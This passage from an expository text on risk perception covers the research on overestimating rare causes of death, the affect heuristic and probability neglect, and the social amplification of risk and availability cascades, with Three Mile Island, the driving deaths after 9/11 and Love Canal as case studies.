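| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 6,240 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 27,200 |

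The rule is only an illustration and ignores how vivid a cause is, but it reproduces the general pattern of overestimating rare causes and underestimating common ones. The students also overestimated unsensational rare causes such as measles, which they estimated killed 331 people a year when the true figure was about 5. Errors for such rare causes are more likely to be too high than too low because nobody can guess fewer than zero deaths.

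Hertwig and colleagues tested the argument by analyzing their data in both directions. When they started from the true death tolls and looked up people's estimates, they found, as usual, that people overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. When they started from the estimates instead, the causes people judged rare were, on average, more common than people thought, and the causes they judged common were rarer. Regression toward the mean predicts both results, whereas a simple tendency to exaggerate rare dangers predicts only the first.

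The two results did not mirror each other perfectly, so random error may not be the whole explanation. Random errors also tend to cancel out in an average, yet the averages from 1978 were still strongly compressed. Uncertainty may also contribute. Someone who doesn't know how many people die of botulism may sensibly guess closer to the death toll of a typical cause to reduce her likely error. If most people do this, averaging their answers will not remove the compression. Hertwig and colleagues mention this possibility, along with the simpler one that people avoid very large numbers.

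Students put homicide at about twice the figure the rule gives and diabetes at about a third of it. Neither random error nor cautious guessing explains these deviations. Two groups of students deviated in much the same way, so something systematic must have influenced them. Lichtenstein and colleagues thought the influence was partly drama and publicity, but in 1978 they did not test statistically whether dramatic causes as a class differed from undramatic ones.

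### What people might be remembering

Hertwig and colleagues noted that researchers had usually brought in availability to explain these judgments after the fact, without testing specific predictions from it. They compared four accounts of what people might be doing:

- **Recall.** People count the cases they remember among family, friends and acquaintances.
- **Fluency.** People go by how easily they process the name of a risk. The researchers measured this first by how often German newspapers and magazines mentioned the risk and later by how quickly participants recognized its name.
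- **Regressed frequency.** People keep a roughly accurate tally of how common each risk is, but their judgments shrink somewhat toward the average.
- **Risk category.** People know only that diseases kill more than accidents, and accidents more than natural hazards, and they judge each risk by the average for its category.

Students in Berlin compared the same 106 pairs of causes of death. They also judged which of two cancers or two infections had more new cases a year. They were right on 71 percent of the pairs of causes of death, about as often as the Americans in 1978. Recall and regressed frequency predicted the choices best. Across two studies, predictions from these two of how many people would choose each risk were typically off by about 20 percentage points. Predictions from risk category were off by 29 points, and those from fluency, which did well only for cancers, by 27.

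The two best accounts, that people have good knowledge of frequencies and that they rely on a handful of acquaintances, are compatible because deaths among acquaintances are a fairly good guide to frequency. When Hertwig and colleagues asked 40 people how many deaths from each cause they could recall in their own circle, the ranking of the causes by recalled deaths had a correlation of 0.77 with the ranking by actual deaths in Germany. They suggest this is because people remember a relative's death whether it came from a plane crash or a heart attack, while newspapers favor unusual deaths.

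Recall is also better at explaining mistakes. In 199 of the 736 comparisons in the two studies, most people chose the less common risk. Someone with a roughly accurate tally would never do this, but recall correctly predicted 162 of these majority errors. But it also predicted a majority error in 74 comparisons where most people were right, and it often gave no prediction at all. In the second study, students could recall more cases of one disease than of the other in only about a quarter of the pairs. Hertwig and colleagues think people have several strategies and switch when one gives no answer.

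Counting remembered cases among acquaintances is a form of the availability heuristic, so these results support one version of Tversky and Kahneman's idea. They give less support to the version that attributes people's errors to newspaper coverage.

### Pachur's reanalysis

Thorsten Pachur, one of the researchers in the Berlin studies, later tested directly whether people overestimate dramatic causes of death. He searched the 816 articles that had cited the 1978 study and asked other researchers for unpublished data. He included only studies that covered at least 20 of the original 41 causes. Three datasets contained both frequency judgments and measures of media coverage: the original American one (74 people), the German one from 2005 (45 people), and a Swiss one that Pachur and two colleagues published in 2012 (85 people). Another eight datasets, from five articles, contained only frequency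 judgments.

The Oregon researchers had never defined a "dramatic" cause, so Pachur classified the causes using their remarks in the two original articles. He counted 22 as dramatic, including homicide, tornadoes, drowning and most cancers, and 17 as nondramatic, including heart disease, stroke, diabetes and asthma. He left out suicide and deaths related to pregnancy because the articles gave no basis for classifying them.

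This method is biased toward finding an effect in the 1978 data, because some of the remarks were about which causes the 1978 students had overestimated or underestimated. But Pachur also had an independent measure. He asked 250 Americans to rate how dramatic each cause was, from 1 to 9, and their ratings largely agreed with his categories, with a correlation of 0.70.

Pachur then ranked the causes in each dataset by actual deaths, by judged deaths and by media coverage, and converted the ranks to a scale from 0 to 1. In a list of 41 causes, the 11th rarest has an actual rank of 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. If people's estimates place it 21st, its judged rank is 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5, and the distortion is +0.25. He tested whether this distortion was greater for dramatic causes, after allowing for how common each cause was.

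Pachur reported the strength of the evidence as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 8 means that the data are eight times as probable if drama makes a difference as if it does not. A factor of 1/8 means that they are eight times as probable if drama makes no difference. He treated values between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive. The table gives two factors in each cell, the first for his categories and the second for the drama ratings.

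| Dataset | Drama and media coverage | Drama and people's judgments |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1978 | 747; 28,120 | 8.2; 6.2 |
| Germany, 2005 | 1.9; 62 | 0.22; 0.14 |
| Switzerland, 2012 | 15,941; 19,907 | 0.22; 0.07 |
| These three together | 2,430; 210,914 | 0.14; 0.20 |
| All 11 datasets | Not measured in eight of them | 0.40; 0.67 |

There is overwhelming evidence that media coverage favored dramatic causes of death in all three countries, even though researchers measured coverage in different ways. The 1978 data moderately support the original claim that people also overestimate how often these causes kill, but the German and Swiss data give moderate to strong evidence against it. In the three datasets combined, people's judgments are five to seven times as probable if drama makes no difference to them as if it does.

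This conclusion is less secure when all 11 datasets are included. The Bayes factors still lean against an effect, but Pachur reports in an appendix that they are inconclusive. The drama ratings have a small positive effect, with a 95 percent interval that narrowly excludes zero. The data are therefore compatible with a slight tendency to overestimate dramatic causes, but not a strong one. Across all 11 datasets, people ranked dramatic causes roughly two places too high in a list of 41, relative to nondramatic ones. In the three main datasets, the corresponding error in media coverage was about ten places. None of the ten datasets collected after 1978 provides even moderate evidence of an effect when analyzed separately.

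Pachur found that, in the three main datasets, the number of deaths in people's own social circles strongly predicted their judgments even after he controlled for actual frequency and media coverage, with a Bayes factor of about 120. The factor for media coverage was 0.17, which is evidence against a link, and only the 1978 data showed one. People did not recall dramatic deaths in their circles more readily than undramatic ones. Pachur infers that people keep track of where their examples come from and give less weight to those from the news. This process would be more sophisticated than the one Tversky and Kahneman described, but the evidence for it is correlational, and nobody has directly observed participants discounting examples from the news.

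Ranks cannot show whether people's estimates are too high overall, because they would stay the same if everyone doubled all their numbers. The analysis may also miss smaller distortions that leave the order of the causes unchanged. Pachur argues that the method can detect an effect because it found one in the 1978 data. He limits his conclusion to frequency judgments, so media coverage may still amplify people's concern about a hazard or raise their risk ratings.

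### From familiar causes to hazards without records

The evidence that people overestimate dangers because they are vivid is therefore much weaker than the claim's popularity suggests. The original study supports the claim only in a relative sense, and later studies mostly failed to find the effect. Compression has held up better, since Hertwig and colleagues found it again in Germany. Because of compression, people tend to overestimate deaths from rare causes, including less vivid ones such as measles as well as vivid ones such as tornadoes.

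All these findings concern familiar hazards for which official statistics exist. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that the same biases affect judgments about hazards without adequate statistics, such as genetic engineering research and nuclear waste disposal, and might even be stronger, but they had no data on this. The later results weaken their case that drama influences frequency judgments, but they do not show that people judge unfamiliar hazards well.

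People may estimate ordinary causes of death partly by remembering victims they knew, but they cannot do this for a hazard that has not yet killed anyone. They might rely on news stories, films or their own imagination instead, and so overestimate the danger. Or they might take the lack of victims as a sign of safety and underestimate it.

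## The affect heuristic and probability neglect

People can judge a hazard by how they feel about it, even if they cannot recall any of its victims. Psychologists use the word "affect" for the feeling that something is good or bad, from a mild liking for solar panels to terror at the thought of a plane crash. People use the affect heuristic when they judge how risky or beneficial something is by their overall feeling about it. Strong feelings may also lead people to disregard how likely a harm is, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls probability neglect.

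### Risks and benefits in people's minds

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, point out that riskier activities probably tend to be more beneficial, because society tends to ban things that are both dangerous and useless. But people often rate the things they consider riskier as less beneficial. They tend to see vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as very beneficial and not very risky, and smoking, alcohol and food additives as risky and not very beneficial.

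This inverse relation hardly appeared in the 1978 ratings of 30 hazards, perhaps because no participant rated both risks and benefits. But Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, measured it in two ways and found it robust. The relation depended on a person's overall opinion of the activity. People who liked an activity tended to rate its risks low and its benefits high, and those who disliked it did the reverse.

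People's ratings of risk and benefit could be inversely related even if feelings had no influence on them. Someone asked about the risk of X-rays might weigh the good against the harm and report the balance, then do the same when asked about the benefits. If she thought the good outweighed the harm, she would rate the risk low and the benefit high. Finucane and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether feelings play a part.

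### Judging in five seconds

In one experiment, 54 psychology students at the University of Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants. About half had no time limit, and the others had 5.2 seconds for each rating. Feelings come faster than judgments based on weighing pros and cons, so Finucane and colleagues expected the hurried students to rely more on feelings and to show a stronger inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit.

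For each item, the researchers checked whether the students who saw more benefit also saw less risk. The average correlation was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others. The largest difference was for alcoholic drinks, where the correlation was −0.71 for the hurried students and 0.07 for the others. When the researchers compared each student's own ratings across the items, the average correlations were −0.45 and −0.33, a difference just short of statistical significance. The results are in the predicted direction, but with fewer than 30 students in each group they are not strong evidence.

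### Changing one rating by informing people about the other

In the other experiment, more than 200 students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each student's texts made only one of four claims: that the technologies' risks were high, that their risks were low, that their benefits were high, or that their benefits were low. The text on the low risks of nuclear power, for example, described its safety record and federal inspectors but not its usefulness.

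After reading that text, students lowered their average rating of nuclear power's risk from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02. The affect heuristic predicts the higher benefit rating, because good news about safety makes people like the technology more, and they judge its benefits by that feeling. Someone who reasoned that society tolerates dangerous things only when they are useful would have lowered the benefit rating, if they changed it at all.

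Individual students' ratings were less consistent than the averages. The texts moved the rating they targeted in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45 percent of cases, stayed the same in 31 percent and moved the opposite way in 23 percent.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, 2022) repeated this experiment with the original texts and 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table gives the average change in the rating of whichever the text did not mention, risk or benefit.

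| What people read | What the text did not mention | Change on the 10-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Risks are high | Benefits | −1.01 |
| Risks are low | Benefits | +0.74 |
| Benefits are high | Risks | −0.62 |
| Benefits are low | Risks | −0.14 |

Three of the four results match the original prediction. In the fourth, people who read about low benefits lowered their benefit ratings but did not come to see more risk. Efendic and colleagues suggest that a text about low benefits may arouse little feeling, or that people may know that useless technologies are seldom dangerous.

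The replication makes it fairly certain that information about a technology's risks changes judgments of its benefits, and vice versa, at least for these three technologies. It does not show that feelings are the reason, because neither team measured whether the texts changed people's feelings and whether that change produced the new ratings. Efendic and colleagues consider an explanation based more on reasoning plausible. They also suggest that people may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". In that case, people who gave nuclear power a higher risk rating would be expressing a lower opinion of it, not necessarily a belief about accidents.

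Similar doubts apply to dread, the rating dimension that best predicts how risky people consider a hazard. Many psychologists treat dread as a measure of emotion. For the doctoral thesis *Judging dread*, Griffiths (2015) gave 1,838 people from 28 countries neutrally or emotionally worded questionnaires about hazards. The emotional wording did not change their estimates of how severe the consequences would be, and these estimates dominated the dread factor. Emotion was mainly associated with the questions about control and choice. Griffiths concluded that a high dread score is mostly an unemotional judgment that the consequences would be severe.

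Even if feelings are the cause, they can lower a risk rating as well as raise it. People who read about a technology's advantages rated its risks lower, though they had learned nothing about its safety.

### Risk as feelings

*Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* (Slovic and colleagues, 2005) distinguishes risk as analysis, which uses logic and scientific deliberation, from risk as feelings, people's fast and instinctive reactions to danger. The second phrase comes from *Risk as Feelings*, a 2001 article by George Loewenstein, Elke Weber, Christopher Hsee and Ned Welch. It mainly argues that fear can directly influence what people do, even against their own assessment of the danger.

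Loewenstein and colleagues distinguished emotions people expect to feel later from emotions they feel while deciding. An investor may expect to regret buying a share if its price falls, and can include that regret in a calm calculation. A parachutist at the door of the plane is afraid now. Most theories of choice had accounted for expected regret but not for immediate fear. Yet fear may leave the parachutist unable to jump, even while sincerely believing that the jump is safe. In the terms used for the fuel depot, the parachutist's frequency judgment is accurate, but the decision weight is much too high.

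People's fear of a risk can differ from their beliefs about it because fear and belief respond to different things. Loewenstein and colleagues argued that fear depends heavily on how vividly people can picture an outcome and how soon it will come, and much less on its probability. They used a lottery to illustrate the same pattern in pleasant feelings. People picture winning in much the same way whether the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million. In laboratory studies they cited, people waiting for an electric shock showed physical signs of fear that varied with how strong they expected the shock to be, but hardly with its likelihood, as long as there was some chance of it. In one study, people's heart rates were no different when the shock was certain than when its chance was 50 percent.

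### The price of avoiding a shock

In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) tested whether this insensitivity extends to people's choices. They asked some participants what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20, and others what they would pay to avoid a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. Nobody received a shock. The table gives the median answers.

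| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| An electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People would pay 18 times as much to avoid the cash loss when its probability was 99 percent rather than 1 percent, but less than one and a half times as much to avoid the shock. At 99 percent they would pay more to avoid the cash loss than the shock, but at 1 percent they would pay seven times as much to avoid the shock as the cash loss.

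Standard theories of choice cannot easily explain such a reversal. In these theories, people can give a 1 percent chance too much weight, but that weight does not depend on the outcome. Rottenstreich and Hsee suggested that the weight may stay the same for different sums of money but change when one outcome arouses more feeling than another.

However, a shock and a cash loss differ in how easy they are to price, as well as in the emotion they provoke. People can easily multiply a $20 loss by a probability of 1 percent. A shock has no price, so people have to invent one, and they may do it roughly and without adjusting it much for the probability. An unemotional outcome that is equally hard to price might produce the same pattern.

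Rottenstreich and Hsee also ran a version of the experiment with a pleasant outcome, but its result did not replicate. They asked 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favorite movie star. When people were certain to get the prize they chose, 35 percent preferred the kiss. When they had only a 1 percent chance of getting it, 70 percent did. Klein and colleagues (2018) gave 7,218 people the same choice in *Many Labs 2*, a large replication project by many laboratories. They found that 51 percent preferred the kiss when the prize was certain and 47 percent when it was unlikely, a very small difference in the opposite direction.

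The entry *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists this failure as the only attempt to replicate the paper, so the shock result has not failed a direct test. The failure of the companion result is still a reason for caution. The prices in the table are best read as one striking result about an imagined shock, and do not show that emotion generally makes people ignore probability.

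### Sunstein's argument

Sunstein used the shock prices as a central piece of evidence in *Probability Neglect* (*Yale Law Journal*, 2002). He argued that when a danger arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad the outcome would be and give little thought to how unlikely it is.

He also ran a small experiment in which law students said how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, and the description of the cancer was either plain or gruesome. Students offered more when the description was gruesome. The amounts for the two risks differed by much less than a factor of ten, especially when the description was gruesome.

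That result supports his claim only in part. Students who read the plain description also responded much less to the probability than a simple calculation would require, so some of the insensitivity did not come from strong emotion. Few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million.

Sunstein also discussed public alarms, including those over the chemical waste buried at Love Canal in New York State, Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, and the anthrax letters of 2001. In his view, people reacted to the worst case and the government often followed them. These episodes are harder to interpret than the experiments because nobody gave the public a probability that it then ignored. Residents of Love Canal may have thought illness was likely, or distrusted the officials who told them it was not, and in either case they may still have been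 taking probability into account.

Sunstein argues that when people overlook how unlikely a harm is, governments should generally inform them instead of giving in to their demands, and that institutions such as cost-benefit analysis should protect policy from unfounded fears. If information does not help, he thinks the government should still act where the benefits exceed the costs. In his view, fear is itself a harm and leads to others when frightened people change how they live. He also suggests that officials could use the same psychology to draw attention to serious risks that people neglect, by describing the worst case vividly.

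### Errors or values

In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), a review of Sunstein's later book *Laws of Fear*, Dan Kahan, Paul Slovic, Donald Braman and John Gastil objected that Sunstein was treating differences in values as mistakes. They argued that people's cultural outlooks shape which dangers they worry about, and that emotional reactions help them see what a hazard means for the things they care about. Someone who fears nuclear power may be objecting to a society in which distant companies and officials impose dangers on everyone else. If so, experts who dismiss that fear as a miscalculation are overruling a political view without admitting it.

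Slovic and Weber (2002), in *Perception of Risk Posed by Extreme Events*, argue that experts also make a value judgment when they choose how to measure risk. They list nine ways to express the deaths that a chemical plant might cause, including deaths per million people, deaths per ton of chemical produced and years of life expectancy lost. Counting lost years gives a child's death more weight than an old person's, while counting deaths treats them alike.

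Sunstein replied in *Misfearing* (2006) that an outlook that shapes people's beliefs about facts is also a source of error. Whether a waste dump causes cancer does not depend on anyone's politics. He argued that a democratic government should respect its citizens' values but has no duty to act on their factual mistakes.

Sunstein's critics are right that demands for regulation can reflect a view about fairness, as with the fuel depot. The shock prices are much harder to defend in this way, since no moral outlook makes a 99 percent chance of a shock only slightly worse than a 1 percent chance. To show that a particular fear is a case of probability neglect, one would need evidence that the frightened person would react in much the same way if the probability were far lower, not just evidence that the hazard arouses strong feelings.

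### Driving after September 11

The best-known estimate of how many deaths fear can cause concerns American travelers. After hijackers crashed four airliners on September 11, 2001, many people avoided flying for a time, and some drove instead, although driving a long distance is considerably more dangerous than flying it.

Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, looked for an effect of the September 11 attacks on road deaths in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004). He compared deaths in the last three months of 2001 with the average for the same months in the previous five years and estimated that 353 additional people had died, more than the number of passengers killed on the four planes. In a 2006 article, he extended the period to a year and raised the estimate to about 1,500.

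Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon (2009) reached very different figures in *Driving Fatalities after 9/11*. After allowing for trends, weather and other influences, they attributed 327 deaths a month in late 2001 to travelers' response to the attacks, and possibly as many as 2,300 in all.

In *Driving under the Influence (of Stress)*, published the same year, Jenny Su and colleagues reanalyzed Gigerenzer's data and found no significant national increase in either road deaths or miles driven. Deaths did rise significantly in the Northeast, as did fatal accidents in which the police cited someone for alcohol or drugs. They thought stress made people near the attacks drive worse, which would mean that the deaths had little to do with avoiding planes.

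Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer answered in *9/11, Act II* (2012) with state-level data. Driving had increased more in states close to New York and in states where good roads and plentiful cars made driving easy. States with larger increases in driving also tended to have larger increases in road deaths. This supports the idea that the extra driving led to more deaths, although a comparison of states cannot show that the additional drivers would otherwise have flown.

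The estimates vary partly because the effect is small compared with ordinary road deaths. About 42,000 people died on American roads in 2001, so 353 additional deaths in three months is an increase of roughly 3 percent for that period. A slightly different assumption about how many people would have died anyway can double the estimate or eliminate it. Deaths probably did increase, but the size and causes of the increase are still disputed.

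It is also unclear how much, if at all, the travelers misjudged the risks. In October 2001 nobody knew how likely further hijackings were, and new security checks had made flying slower and less pleasant. Some people may have driven to avoid the queues. Others may have considered the new danger of flying without thinking about the danger of driving at all.

### Dangers that people do not feel

People who neglect probability can respond too weakly to a risk as well as too strongly, though writers usually cite probability neglect to explain why people worry too much. People offered $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of a shock and $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance. If a fair price is proportional to the probability, these offers are inconsistent, but we can't tell from them which one is wrong. If $10 is right for the 99 percent chance, avoiding the 1 percent chance is worth about 10 cents, and $7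 is about 70 times too much. If $7 is right for the 1 percent chance, avoiding the 99 percent chance is worth $693, and $10 is far too little.

The same problem arises between hazards. A person might face a one-in-a-million chance of dying in a terrorist attack this year and a one-in-ten chance of dying from an illness that has no symptoms yet. The illness is 100,000 times as likely to kill her. If she goes by her feelings, she may stop taking the train but forget to book the operation, because the attack is easy to picture and the illness is only a number on a laboratory report. The probabilities have too little influence on her, so she does too much about the attack and too little about the illness.

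Loewenstein and colleagues noted that people feel little fear of cars, guns, smoking or unsafe sex, even when they know the risks, but may be terrified by a spider in a cage. They suspected that humans evolved to fear some of the things that threatened their ancestors, but have not had time to evolve a similar fear of cars and cigarettes.

Sunstein's proposal to use vivid warnings for neglected risks is meant to correct this second kind of error. It works only if officials already know which risks are large, and they cannot learn that from the strength of the public's feelings. They need a probability estimate from another source.

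## How societies amplify or play down risks

Most of the studies described so far questioned people one at a time. In daily life, people hear about dangers from neighbors, reporters, officials and campaigners, who can make a hazard seem larger or smaller. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), by Kasperson, Renn and colleagues including Paul Slovic, proposed a framework for this process to explain why events that specialists considered minor sometimes caused great public concern and heavy economic losses. In social amplification, media, institutions and groups make the response to a hazard larger than its direct harm, while in attenuation they make it smaller.

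### From an event to its consequences

The process usually starts with a risk event, such as an accident, the discovery of pollution or a report that people have been exposed to something harmful. News of the event reaches the public as signals, which can be anything from a radiation reading to a rumor.

People and organizations, which Kasperson and colleagues call amplification stations, then pass the signals on. They include the scientists who assess the risk, the agencies that manage it, the news media, activist groups, opinion leaders and circles of friends. Each station drops some signals, strengthens or weakens others, and adds something of its own. A scientist may report how much of a pollutant a factory emits, an official may add that the amount is above the legal limit, and a newspaper may add a photograph of the playground next door.

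Kasperson and colleagues thought that the most important features of the information were how much of it there is, how far experts dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what associations its words carry. They suspected that even balanced coverage can raise alarm if there is enough of it, because reassuring claims may not cancel out frightening ones.

Next, people interpret what they have heard. They use heuristics such as availability, apply their own values, and compare impressions with friends and political allies. Then they decide whether to act, for example by protesting, moving house or refusing to buy a product.

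People's responses to a risk have secondary effects, such as falling sales and property prices, lawsuits, higher insurance costs, new regulations and a loss of trust in institutions. Other people notice these effects and react to them, so the consequences can spread to places that the original event did not affect. For example, Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. Rival French cheesemakers were pleased until worldwide consumption of the cheese, from all producers, fell by more than 25 percent.

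### Three Mile Island and signal value

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor was the team's main example of amplification.

| Stage | At Three Mile Island |
|---|---|
| Event | An accident released radioactivity that was unlikely to kill anyone |
| Signals and stations | News coverage was massive and included a report that a hydrogen bubble might blow the top off the reactor within two days |
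| Interpretation | Many people concluded that the industry did not fully understand or control its reactors |
| Behavior | Public opposition to nuclear power grew |
| Secondary effects | The plant's owner suffered devastating losses, regulators tightened their rules, and reactors worldwide operated less |

The response may also have increased the physical danger. Operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, and shutdown and restart are by far the riskiest phases of operation.

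Kasperson and colleagues argued that conventional risk analysis greatly underestimates the cost of such an accident because it leaves out the indirect effects. They are right that a company or government should plan for these effects. But most of the costs came from the response to the accident, so those costs are not evidence that the response was justified.

A better justification comes from what Slovic calls signal value, the extent to which an accident suggests that worse may follow. A train wreck can kill many people without causing much wider alarm, because railways are familiar and well understood. A small accident at a reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause great concern if people conclude that nobody has the technology under control. Events that injure no one can also have signal value, and Kasperson and colleagues mention regulators who resign for reasons of conscience and scientists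 who disagree about whether a health study is valid.

Alarm of this kind can be sound reasoning. Suppose that serious reactor accidents happen either once in 10,000 reactor-years or once in 500, and that a citizen gives the higher rate only a 10 percent chance of being right. Reactors have run for 500 reactor-years when the first serious accident happens. If the lower rate is correct, the chance of at least one accident by then is about 5 percent. If the higher rate is correct, it is about 63 percent. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the higher rate is correct is now:

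(0.10 × 0.63) ÷ (0.10 × 0.63 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.59

Her estimate of the yearly accident rate per reactor therefore rises about fourfold, from 1 in 3,400 to 1 in 800, even if the accident killed nobody. A train wreck would hardly change her estimate for railways, because she already has a long record to judge them by.

The result depends on what she believed beforehand. If she had thought the higher rate had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, the accident would have raised that chance to about 1 in 80. Two reasonable people can therefore draw very different conclusions from the same accident.

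### Dangers that draw little attention

Attenuation involves the same stages, but it is harder to notice because it often consists of what people do not say or do. Kasperson and colleagues cite radon gas in homes, smoking, driving without a seat belt, and aflatoxins, highly carcinogenic substances that can occur in peanut butter. Scientists had documented these dangers well, but the public showed relatively little interest.

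The US government's response to smoking was very small relative to the harm. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, cite an estimate that tobacco killed about 400,000 Americans a year. Yet in the late 1970s, when chemical waste was causing national alarm, the government's response to smoking was almost entirely health warnings, which it undermined by paying generous subsidies to tobacco farmers.

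The framework suggests why. Smokers die one at a time, often decades after they start, so there is no single event to report, and newspapers give little space to deaths from disease. Smoking is also familiar, so another death from it does not suggest a new danger. With little public pressure, politicians had little reason to act, and people may have taken this inaction as a sign that there was no emergency.

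Experts can play down a risk before the public hears of it. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was assessing ethylene dibromide, a chemical that farmers used to fumigate soil and grain. Americans were anxious about contaminated food and groundwater at the time, so the agency concentrated on those two routes of exposure, even though it knew that leaded gasoline also released significant amounts of the chemical into the air. As a result, journalists, politicians and the public heard about the cancer risk from food and water, but not about the risk from the air.

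Kasperson and colleagues think playing down some risks is necessary, since nobody could cope with daily life while responding to every hazard. But it may also keep people from taking precautions that would save lives.

### Availability cascades

The economist Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described a more specific way alarm can spread, the availability cascade. When people express a belief, others think of it more often, find it more plausible and repeat it, which makes it come to mind even more easily.

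Two processes drive the cascade. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a risk adopt what others appear to believe. In a reputational cascade, people say what will win approval or avoid blame, whatever they privately think. Kuran and Sunstein see signs of a reputational cascade after TWA flight 800 crashed in 1996, killing all 230 people on board. They report indications that officials did not believe terrorists were responsible. The officials still treated the claim as serious in public, because denying it would have seemed callous.

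People in an informational cascade can all be reasoning well. In a simple version of the economic models behind this idea, the residents of a town announce one after another whether they think a well is poisoned. At first they consider it equally likely to be poisoned or safe. Each has a private clue that is right two times out of three and hears all the earlier announcements. If the first two residents both say "poisoned", the third should agree even if her own clue points to "safe", because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position, so the announcements from the third onward add no information.

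If the well is safe, the first two clues are both wrong in one case out of nine. If the clues disagree, the next two residents are in the same position as the first two. Overall, the town wrongly concludes that the well is poisoned in one case out of five, however many people live there. If the residents had pooled their private clues, a large town would almost never be wrong. Likewise, if the well is poisoned, the town has a one in five chance of settling on "safe".

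Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who deliberately try to start cascades. They can be activists, companies or officials, with selfish or unselfish motives. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems, but they worry about cascades that spread false beliefs and lead to wasteful laws. Their proposed remedies include peer review and a public database of scientific information about risks.

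### Love Canal

Kuran and Sunstein's longest example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953, the Hooker Chemical Company filled it with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste, then covered the waste with dirt and sold the site to the local school board for $1. A school and a neighborhood of more than 200 houses followed. The canal overflowed in 1976 after years of heavy rain and snow, and the local press began to report that residents feared for their health. Lois Gibbs, who lived nearby, went door to door to organize protests and became president of the homeowners' association.

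In August 1978 the state health commissioner declared an emergency and sought to move pregnant women and children under two out of the area. Other residents asked why their health mattered less, and the state soon agreed to relocate 239 families. In May 1980 the *New York Times* published a leaked study that had found chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents but had not yet been peer reviewed. That month a group of residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up hazardous waste sites, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion.

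Kuran and Sunstein regarded this as a costly mistake. An expert panel appointed by the governor endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, and other scientists later discredited the chromosome study. In 1982 the EPA concluded from 6,000 samples that there was no evidence of environmental contamination. Kuran and Sunstein thought no one had proved that the waste ever posed a significant risk to anyone. They thought campaigns and tax incentives for better diet and exercise could probably have saved tens of thousands of lives a year for much less money.

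Later studies found more contamination than this account suggests. In blood samples taken while people still lived near the canal, researchers detected three of the eight chemicals they tested for in most participants. Those who lived closest had higher levels of two of them. In *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents, Niagara Falls, New York* (2011), Austin and colleagues found that premature births were significantly more common among residents before the relocation than in the rest of the state. They also found more birth defects than expected among boys born from 1983 to 1996, although that result could be due to chance.

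The findings on deaths and cancer are more reassuring. *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2008) reported 725 deaths among 6,181 people followed until 1996, 1.04 times the number expected from state death rates. Deaths from injuries, including accidents and suicides, were 1.41 times the expected number, but the researchers could not tell whether the chemicals or the stress of the episode played any part. *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2009) reported 304 cancers, slightly fewer than expected. Bladder and kidney cancers were more than 40 percent above the expected number, but there were too few cases to rule out chance.

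These results are strong evidence against the worst predictions, but they cannot show that staying would have been safe. The evacuation ended the residents' exposure, and the researchers did not count deaths before 1978 or cancers diagnosed before 1979. Some former residents rejected the research altogether. Scott (2008), in *Former Residents Gather for 30th Anniversary of Love Canal Emergency Declaration*, reports that Gibbs accused health officials of a "final whitewash".

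The case for the response to Love Canal also includes its effects at other sites. Clapp (2009) recalls in *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished* that people called Love Canal a "warning signal" for other communities that might face similar exposures. On this view, an evaluation of the Superfund law should count its benefits at other dumps as well as at Love Canal.

Love Canal had several features of an availability cascade, but a cascade can spread true beliefs as well as false ones, so showing that residents were wrong requires separate evidence about the chemicals. Kuran and Sunstein invite readers who dispute an example to treat the dispute as one about that case, not about their general argument. That is a fair defense of the mechanism, but they chose their cases to illustrate it, so the cases cannot show how often cascades mislead people.

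### Testing the framework

An early test, *Social amplification of risk: the media and public response*, used a database of 128 hazard events to compare physical consequences, media coverage and public perceptions with social and economic effects. It concluded that amplification substantially shaped those effects and varied systematically with the characteristics of the risk. This systematic variation suggests that the public does not react at random. But heavy coverage may accompany large losses partly because reporters and the public both respond to how serious an event seems, and it is hard to separate the effect of coverage from that of apparent seriousness by comparing past events.

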